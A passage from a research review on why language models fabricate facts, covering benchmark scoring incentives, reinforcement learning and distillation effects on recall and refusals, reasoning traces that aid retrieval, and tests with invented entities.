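A student might also learn confidence from its teacher along with facts. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) attributes some students' fabrications to overconfidence that their teachers acquired in reinforcement learning. As evidence, it reports that the right answer often appeared among 16 attempts but wasn't the most common one. That pattern is consistent with guessing, but it doesn't show where the guessing came from.

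### When guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that we should expect models to make some false statements even before any fine-tuning. A model can't work out birthdays or founding years from other facts. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect a freshly pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished model could in principle avoid these errors by answering only what it has stored and declining everything else. They argue that this rarely happens because of the way developers score models.

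Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A student with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so the student should guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 points on average, and declining is much better.

In general, let *p* be the chance of being right and *c* the cost of an error. Guessing pays if

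$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 sets it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. A threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) For the student with a 5% chance, declining is the better choice if the penalty is above 0.053 points. Very small penalties would therefore discourage the wildest guesses, provided the student can tell a 5% chance from a 50% one.

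Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Penalizing errors can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o mini narrowly beats Claude 3 Haiku when only right answers count, but when each error loses a point, it scores −81.9 to Haiku's −14.5.

Artificial Analysis uses this penalty in a test of 6,000 specialist questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It tells each model that declining is better than answering wrongly. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, and so scored zero, would have come fourth. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the most right answers, with 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions.

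Test scores influence which models developers release and which training methods they keep, though Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strong that influence is. A score doesn't change a model's weights by itself, but reinforcement learning uses the same scoring rule to update the weights directly.

### Reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times, declining 15 times and guessing correctly once by luck. DeepSeek's formula for comparing attempts gives the lucky guess a score of about +3.9 and each refusal −0.26. The update makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to decline. If every problem has an answer, a refusal can never score above the average of its group, because it always receives the lowest possible reward.

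Kang and colleagues showed that changing the reward changes whether a model guesses. They trained Llama 2 with a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options earned an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for declining was also −3, but declined to answer them when it was 0.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the effects of ordinary training on mathematics. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only right answers. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, instructing them to reply "I don't know" where appropriate. OpenAI's o3-mini had made many of these by altering ordinary problems. In one, the task is to work out how many words a speech should contain,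 but the length of time it should last is missing.

Refusals were already uncommon before training, and afterwards they almost disappeared. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% after. Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after each kind of training. The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, come from the SelfAware dataset.

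| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |

Adding unanswerable problems to the training mix lowered accuracy on ordinary mathematics, usually by up to 5 points but by 10 on one small test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of these problems, and began to reliably decline to answer them when they made up 30% of the mix.

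The experiment is not enough to support Song and colleagues' inference that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The speech problem visibly lacks a number, and nobody knows where the aliens are. The Port Ellery question, however, looks answerable, so a student can decline it only by detecting that it has no date stored. All the answerable test questions were mathematics, so a model that declined 99% of the SelfAware questions might also have declined many factual questions it could answer. The study does show that rewarding only right answers can nearly eliminate refusals, even when the training problems contain no unfamiliar facts.

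Reinforcement learning on factual questions can also reinforce false claims, because a right answer earns a reward for the whole trace. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models this way and collected false claims from traces that ended in a right answer. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question that included it as an option. After the update that rewarded a claim, the models chose it 4.83 points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false claims from questions outside the training set. The models learned claims they had retracted within the same trace just as well as the others. They also became less likely to abstain on questions about the subject of a rewarded claim.

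Choosing a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the rise in fabrication during ordinary use could be smaller. Still, between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in these traces contained a false claim, so the effect could apply to many sentences.

### Forgetting and answering style

DeepSeek's distillation set is mostly mathematics and code and contains few facts that a student might not know, so the knowledge mismatch may explain little of how training on it changes the student. The student might instead forget facts it knew, or pick up a style of always giving a definite answer.

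Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that forgetting explains the earlier PaLM result. They repeated the experiment mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B. As the model learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts left out of fine-tuning fell by about 15 points. When it was fine-tuned without the unknown facts, that accuracy stayed at 96%.

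They then taught the model invented facts of the form "this place is in that country". Some places had city-like names such as Bergadena, others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee, and two further groups mixed the two. The form of the name mattered a great deal. They had reasoned that it wouldn't matter if training on unknown answers simply taught the model to answer without grounds. The table shows the results for 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity is measured between the model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities.

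| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the model lost 39 points when the facts used city-like names and at most 4 when they used random identifiers. Limited capacity can't explain the difference, since both sets contain the same number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones about similar things, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards placing Milan there too. When they added a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier predictions, the 15-point loss shrank to 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual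 Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

This is good evidence about lost facts, but it has little bearing on Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on facts the model used to know, not how readily the model answers questions about facts it never learned. Random identifiers are also easy to tell from real names, so a guessing habit learned on them might not carry over to real cities.

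This kind of forgetting also explains little about the effect of mathematics traces, because it requires new facts to overwrite old ones and the traces contain few. Billions of tokens of mathematics might wear away stored facts in some other way, which these experiments didn't test. Training on mathematics can also change a model's answering style, which requires no new facts. Refusals nearly disappeared in Song and colleagues' models after such training, but they used reinforcement learning, and distillation might have a different effect.

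The mismatch could still matter in the rest of DeepSeek's training set, whose 178,000 general samples far outnumber the roughly 6,000 examples that were enough to show harm in PaLM 2. DeepSeek made only two or three passes over its data, and PaLM 2 had learned few unknown facts even when its performance peaked, after five or more passes. But a student can probably learn to give a year as its answer long before it learns any particular year.

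An experiment could separate the three causes by sorting factual questions into those the student can and can't answer before distillation. The developer would then train one copy of the student on mathematics traces alone, another with added factual traces that stay within what the student knows, and a third with factual traces that go beyond it. All copies would have to be free to decline. Each cause predicts a different result:

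| Cause | Questions the student could answer before | Questions it could not answer before | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge mismatch | Little change | More confident wrong answers | Only with traces beyond its knowledge |
| Forgetting | More wrong answers | Little change | Wherever training disturbs stored facts |
| Answering style | Little change | Fewer refusals, on any subject | Even with mathematics alone |

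Several causes may well operate at once. Measuring how far a student's weights move during training can help to judge how much is due to forgetting. Prompting the student in other ways for facts it seems to have lost, for example with a few worked examples, would also help. If it then answers correctly, the facts are still in the weights and training has only changed how the student responds.

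## What happens to factual accuracy after reasoning training

Developers have reported opposite effects of reasoning training on factual accuracy. DeepSeek found that R1 improved on SimpleQA, while OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. Yao and colleagues tested 12 released reasoning models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They compared each one with a baseline, either the model it was trained from or a closely related one, and grouped the pairs by type of training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the baseline, then for the reasoning model.

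| Training | Reasoning model | Baseline | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | Same model, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
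| | DeepMath-Zero (7 billion) | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | DeepSeek's Llama student, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | DeepSeek's Llama student, 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | DeepSeek's Qwen student, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
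| | DeepSeek's Qwen student, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

The models trained with both methods did slightly better than their baselines on both tests. Those trained only with reinforcement learning did worse in five of six comparisons, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two thirds of its right answers on TriviaQA. Results for the distilled models varied widely. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student lost 16 points on TriviaQA, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student lost only about one.

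Yao and colleagues conclude that the combined training generally reduces hallucination and that either method alone increases it. Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models fabricate more, and proposed a fix. The tests are large enough that a difference of two points is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is much less clear whether the type of training caused the differences, or whether a lower score means more fabrication.

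### Problems with the baselines

The evidence that the combined training improves factual accuracy is thin. Of the four gains in the first group, only the one for GLM-4-Z1-32B comes from comparing a reasoning model with its own base model. It gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 on SimpleQA, and the SimpleQA gain could easily be chance. Qwen3-32B has the same weights whether thinking is on or off, so its gain shows the effect of writing a reasoning trace, not of training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, but V3 then had its own further training. The base model for GLM-4-Z1-9B was never released, so it was compared with another finished chat model.

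The groups also differ in many ways besides the type of training. R1's developers included writing, translation and factual questions in its training, while DeepMath-Zero's used mathematics problems. A model trained only on mathematics might get worse at trivia under any method. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for these differences because they couldn't afford to train the models themselves.

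Two of the reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B, which makes comparing them fairer. Distillation lowered the original model's score by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 2.3 on SimpleQA, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 5.6 and 3.8. Reinforcement learning did more harm here, although the two models were trained on different data.

The prompts may also have favoured the baselines. A base model has not learned to answer questions in a chat, so Yao and colleagues put three worked examples before each question to show the format. They gave the chat models the same examples inside the user's message. In its report on R1, DeepSeek says that worked examples in the prompt consistently lower the model's performance. The distilled models learned from R1's output and may have the same weakness, in which case part of their drop in accuracy comes from the prompt.

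### Traces that go in circles

The reasoning models sometimes gave wrong answers because of failures that the baselines didn't show. In one, which Yao and colleagues call flaw repetition, the model restates a mistaken idea in slightly different words, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. For example, they asked DeepMath-Zero what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. The model made up a line of dialogue, repeated it with small changes and never gave an answer.

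The other failure is think-answer mismatch, where the final answer contradicts the trace. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace, with some doubt, and then answered Fred Hager with none. (The paper lists Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

Yao and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-32B, to check wrong answers from three reasoning models for both failures. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers with each failure.

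| Model | Training | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both methods | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 7 billion | Distillation only | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The model with the fewest failures is more than four times as large as either of the other two, so its size could explain the difference as well as its training. The paper is also inconsistent about the distilled model, which is the 7-billion-parameter student in the table but the 32-billion-parameter one in the text.

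DeepMath-Zero failed to answer 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. If 14.7% of those failures involved repetition and 4.3% a mismatch, the two problems together affected about 12% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, the two problems would explain only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

### Why lower accuracy is not the same as more fabrication

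A model that reaches its token limit before answering gets the same score as one that invents a date, even though it has told the user nothing false. Small reasoning models probably reach the limit often. *Compress-Distill* lists failure to stop as one of the problems small students had in its experiments with shortened traces. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models handle missing knowledge, reports that gpt-oss-20b tended to exceed the token limit at its medium and high reasoning settings.

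Training on shorter traces might help, since in *Compress-Distill* (2026) it made the students' own reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter, though with some loss of accuracy.

Refusals lower accuracy too, and Yao and colleagues don't report them separately. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student's 16-point loss therefore doesn't show how many more false answers it gave. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B tried every TriviaQA question before distillation, so its error rate was 36.8%. If false answers replaced all the lost correct ones, the error rate rose to 52.8%. If refusals and unfinished traces replaced them, the error rate stayed at 36.8%, and it may even have fallen if the student also declined questions that the original model got wrong.

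Answer accuracy also doesn't measure fabrication in the reasoning trace. Atmakuru and Goyal examined 200 traces in which Olmo-3-7B-Think answered a TriviaQA question correctly, and found an average of almost five sentences with false claims per trace. Users see these claims only if they read the trace.

### Calibration, hidden doubt and changes in the weights

To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In this table, the baseline errors for the last three models are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

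| Model | Training | Baseline error | Error after training | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both methods | 0.146 | 0.120 | +2.7 points |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 | −20.1 points |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 14 billion | Distillation only | 0.112 | 0.127 | −5.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 0.110 | 0.183 | +1.7 points |

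Yao and colleagues associate more hallucination with worse calibration, but the two distilled models don't fit this pattern well. Qwen3-14B's calibration got much worse while its accuracy rose slightly. DeepSeek's student lost a lot of accuracy, but its calibration error grew by only 0.015. That small increase could come from the sampling settings, which varied between models. Less random sampling makes the ten replies agree more often, so a model looks more confident even though its weights are the same.

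Yao and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity at the end of a question whether its answer would be correct. They report that the probe was 63.2% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 47.2% accurate for its distilled version, and conclude that such training destroys some of the model's information about its own uncertainty.

But 63.2% and 47.2% are also the two models' TriviaQA scores. Nine of the ten numbers in the probe table match TriviaQA accuracies from elsewhere in the paper, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The numbers also don't make sense as probe results. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted that the answer was wrong would be about 84.5% accurate, yet the table lists this model's probe accuracy as 15.5%. The table probably contains the wrong numbers, and the probe result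 should not be used as evidence unless a later version of the paper corrects it.

Finally, Yao and colleagues tested whether training erases facts by changing the weights. If it does, the models whose weights changed most should lose the most facts. They calculated the average change per weight in four models and found no such relationship. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed about 290 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, yet GLM's TriviaQA score rose and DeepMath-Zero's fell by 20 points. DeepMath-Zero's weights changed so little that it probably still holds many of the facts it failed to produce.

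This is weak evidence against forgetting in general. An average doesn't show which weights changed or in what direction, and a small change in the wrong place could block access to many facts. The four models also come from different families, whose weights may differ in typical size. The entry for DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student also looks doubtful, because its overall average is higher than the average for each of the three model parts listed in the table. That is possible only if the few remaining weights changed far more.

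### Traces compared with plain answers

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) avoided many of these problems in *Scale or Reason?* (earlier titled *When Does Reasoning Matter?*) by training the students themselves. The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The researchers had it answer every training question both ways, then trained one copy of each student on the plain answers and another on the traces and answers.

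They repeated this with two sets, one of 1.3 million general questions and one of 300,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics set is closer to DeepSeek's recipe.

None of the main tests measures plain recall as SimpleQA does. The closest is a group of three multiple-choice tests on general knowledge, elementary science and common-sense reading of sentences. Another group has two reading tests, which supply a passage containing the answer, and an instruction-following test. The table shows how many points higher or lower the students trained on traces scored than those trained on plain answers.

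| Student | General multiple choice, general training | General multiple choice, mathematics training | Reading and instructions, mathematics training | Open-ended mathematics, mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −6.1 | −14.9 | −23.6 | −5.3 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.2 | −8.1 | −12.5 | +3.2 |
| 3 billion | +3.6 | −0.5 | −11.2 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +5.2 | +6.6 | −6.1 | +14.0 |
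| 14 billion | +8.1 | +8.7 | −1.6 | +14.9 |

With general training data, reasoning traces lowered multiple-choice scores only for the smallest student. With mathematics data, they clearly lowered scores for the two smallest students, made almost no difference at 3 billion parameters, and raised scores for the larger ones. The mathematics itself can't have caused the harm, because both copies of each student trained on the same problems.

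The losses on the reading and instruction tests suggest that missing facts aren't the main cause either. After mathematics training with traces, the smallest student averaged 8.2% on these tests, compared with 31.8% for its twin. In the reading tests, the answer is in the passage, so a student doesn't need to remember it. More likely, the small students had trouble applying the long format outside mathematics. Boizard and colleagues found that traces for wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those for right answers, and that the smaller students often restated the problem or followed dead ends.

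A developer may be able to combine plain answers and reasoning traces. When Boizard and colleagues trained students on plain answers first and used traces for only the last quarter of the examples, the students kept most of the benefit. The exceptions were the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter students on general multiple-choice questions.

The gain of 6.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter student and the large loss for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student come from studies that measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A student can reason its way to an answer on a multiple-choice test by ruling out the other options, while TriviaQA requires it to produce a name. The baselines also differ. Boizard and colleagues compare two kinds of training, so if both made a student forget the same facts, their comparison wouldn't show it.

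### Traces with facts added

A developer can also change the content of the traces. *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025) describes traces collected from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 and enriched with facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. A path through such a graph might lead from a lighthouse to the harbour board that runs it, and then to the year the board was founded. Adding the path to a trace gives the student true statements to imitate at each step.

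In one study, researchers fine-tuned models of various sizes and tested them on more than 22,600 questions from six datasets. Across 168 runs, the smaller reasoning models gave noticeably more accurate answers than the instruction-tuned models they started from, even with a single attempt per question. Training a small model on reasoning traces therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate on factual questions.

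The students probably improved partly because the questions were complex, and a model that writes out the intermediate facts can use each one to find the next. A trace helps less with a SimpleQA question, which the model either can or can't answer from memory. The students may also have made better use of facts they had already stored, as the imitators of ChatGPT probably did, rather than learning many new ones.

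### How much distilled models lose

The five comparisons by Yao and colleagues are the most direct evidence of how distillation alone affects recall. Changes in TriviaQA scores range from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 1.7, with a median loss of 1.1. Only the two smaller DeepSeek students, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost more than two points. DeepSeek trained all four of its students in the comparison on the same traces, and the smaller student lost more in both the Llama and Qwen families. This suggests that model size affects the loss, although the two Llama students also started from different versions of Llama.

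The losses on SimpleQA are considerable as a share of each model's original correct answers, though small in points because the scores started low. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student lost 46%, Qwen3-14B lost 33%, and the two largest students lost just under a quarter each. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost nothing. Large students can keep nearly all their common knowledge and still answer fewer questions about obscure facts correctly, but the scores don't show whether they forgot those facts, declined to answer or failed to finish.

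Yao and colleagues give no accuracy figures for distilled models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. If the pattern in the controlled study carries over to recall, students with 3 billion parameters or fewer would lose the most from training on mathematics traces, and much of that loss would come from trouble with the format. A developer can fix format trouble without adding facts to the weights.

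## What longer thinking does when a fact is missing

Reasoning models can argue from invented facts, but writing a reasoning trace can also help a model recall a real one, even when the question requires no reasoning. The best evidence comes from models that can answer with or without a trace, because both modes use the same weights and so the same stored facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates, up to 100 times per question in each mode.

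The main measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. An answer with a 2% chance on each attempt will appear at least once in 100 attempts 87% of the time, so pass@*k* at high *k* shows whether a model can produce the right answer at all, even if it rarely does. Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models on both tests, and the gap between thinking and not thinking often widened as *k* grew. Thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified at some values of *k*. Qwen3-32B was the weakest of the three models and had the largest relative gain, though a low starting score makes a large relative gain easier.

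Breaking questions into steps explains little of this gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and the models gained no more on questions that need several, although there were too few of those for a firm comparison.

### Filler text and related facts

To test whether the content of a reasoning trace matters, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% without thinking. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The extra tokens therefore help by themselves, presumably because the model does more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 filler tokens and then shrank.

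One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. But in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 when given filler of the same length.

This result seems to conflict with that of the looped model from Thinking Machines, which did no better on SimpleQA Verified when it made more passes through its layers. Both methods add computation without adding weights. Perhaps extra computation helps a model recall a fact only when the model generates extra tokens and has been trained to use them.

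Filler never matched real traces over many attempts, so the content of the traces matters too. The researchers extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list. This worked better than filler of the same length, even with thinking switched off. For example, with thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla as the 10th king of Nepal, but it correctly named Birendra when given the facts about other kings from its own trace.

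The model writes these helpful facts itself, so some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact with a search engine and compared traces whose facts were all true with traces that contained at least one false fact:

| Test | Right answers, all facts true | Right answers, at least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

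Much of the gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question and fitted a line that predicts accuracy in traces with false facts from accuracy in traces without them. If false facts made no difference, the line should have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, a much smaller effect than the original gap suggests. Some groups contained as few as 10 traces, and chance variation in groups that small also pulls a slope below 1, so the real effect may be smaller still. The comparison also does not show that false facts caused the wrong answers, because the model may get both the fact and the answer wrong on an attempt where its recall is poor.

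Keeping only reasoning traces whose facts were all correct would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But identifying those traces requires a search engine, and a user with a search engine could look up the answer. The paper's more useful suggestion is to reward true intermediate facts during training.

### Facts never stored and facts not retrieved

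Thinking can help a model recall a fact only if the fact is in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall. To test whether a model has stored a fact, they show it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. The model must complete the sentence, or answer a question about it, without thinking. If it is right more than half the time on either task, they count the fact as stored.

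A fact counts as known only if the model passes a harder test. It must answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction, and be right more than half the time on all four. For example, it must name the place where Oasis played their first gig and, in the other direction, the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The table shows results for the four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two commercial models. The last column is calculated. Of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, it gives the share that thinking recovered. A small remainder of facts that failed the storage test but that the models got right with thinking is left out.

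| Model | Never stored | Stored, not retrieved | Retrieved only with thinking | Retrieved directly | Recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 11% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0% | 19.0% | 20.3% | 43.5% | 52% |
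| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 58% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that retrieval, not storage, now limits factual accuracy. That holds for the largest models, where only 13% of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro still missed with thinking were not stored in its weights. For the smallest Gemma the figure was 87%, so no amount of thinking could fix most of its errors. The tested facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training, so the unstored share would presumably be higher at every model size for specialist facts that appear less often.

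Gemma's low recovery rates may also be due to its training. Google did not train Gemma 3 to think before answering, so the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. This made the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less consistent. In models trained to think, thinking improved both measures. Those models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not state directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. A distilled student has learned to write long traces, so it might recover more than a Gemma model of the same size, but none of the 13 models in the study was a small distilled one.

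The same contrast between large and small models appears with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But it could directly retrieve only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones, and thinking helped more with the obscure ones. The gap in storage between popular and obscure facts was much larger in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma than in Gemini.

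### Questions about things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* tests models on 62,411 invented things, about which they have no facts to retrieve. The names recombine parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis", "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash". The benchmark includes only names that never appear in a collection of more than 2.6 trillion tokens of text. Models are asked whether each thing exists, what it is, and when and where it originated or happened. Any reply that treats the thing as real counts as a fabrication.

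The table shows how often seven of the 23 tested models or settings did this for a sample of 1,060 invented terms, mostly medical and scientific.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
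| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 32 billion | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |

The two small reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek's student, fabricated far more than Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper interprets this as a weakness of reasoning models. But it did not test the model from which DeepSeek made its student, and Gemma 3 12B, which had no reasoning training, fabricated most of all. The developers' other choices could explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also declined more questions about common, real things than most other models, so part of their lower fabrication comes from a general tendency to decline questions.

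The phrasing of the question made a large difference. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b accepted only 4% of the terms when asked whether they exist, but it gave a place of origin for 73% of them. The model could evidently treat the terms as suspect, yet it answered when the question assumed they existed. The Port Ellery question similarly assumes that the lighthouse switched to electric light and that the year is on record.

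Among the answers it finished, gpt-oss-20b fabricated less at medium effort than at low effort, so more thinking appeared to help. But at medium effort the model reached its token limit on 20% of the questions about meaning and 75% of those about place. If every unfinished trace had ended in a fabrication, the rate for meaning would have been 53%, still just below the 55% at low effort, but the rate for place would have been 86%, well above the 73% at low effort. More thinking therefore did not increase fabrication about the meaning of terms even in the worst case, but the data are inconclusive for most of the other questions. Some unfinished traces may show the flaw repetition that Yao and colleagues found in models that kept returning to the same mistaken idea.

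Within the Qwen3 family, fabrication mostly fell as size rose from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. When asked for the locations of invented events and other named things, the 14-billion-parameter model fabricated an answer 16% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 43% of the time.

Invented names are an extreme case, but they seem to be a reasonable proxy for long-tail facts. Across eight models and several kinds of question, how often models declined questions about invented things correlated strongly with how often they declined questions about rare real things (0.78), and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31). Of 64 refusals that the researchers inspected by hand, 11 still contained a false claim about something related.

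### When the stored facts don't fit the request

A model may also have learned a fact that doesn't meet the user's conditions. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so many of the papers the models have learned about don't qualify. The prompt required the models to fill in every field without explanation, which ruled out "I don't know".

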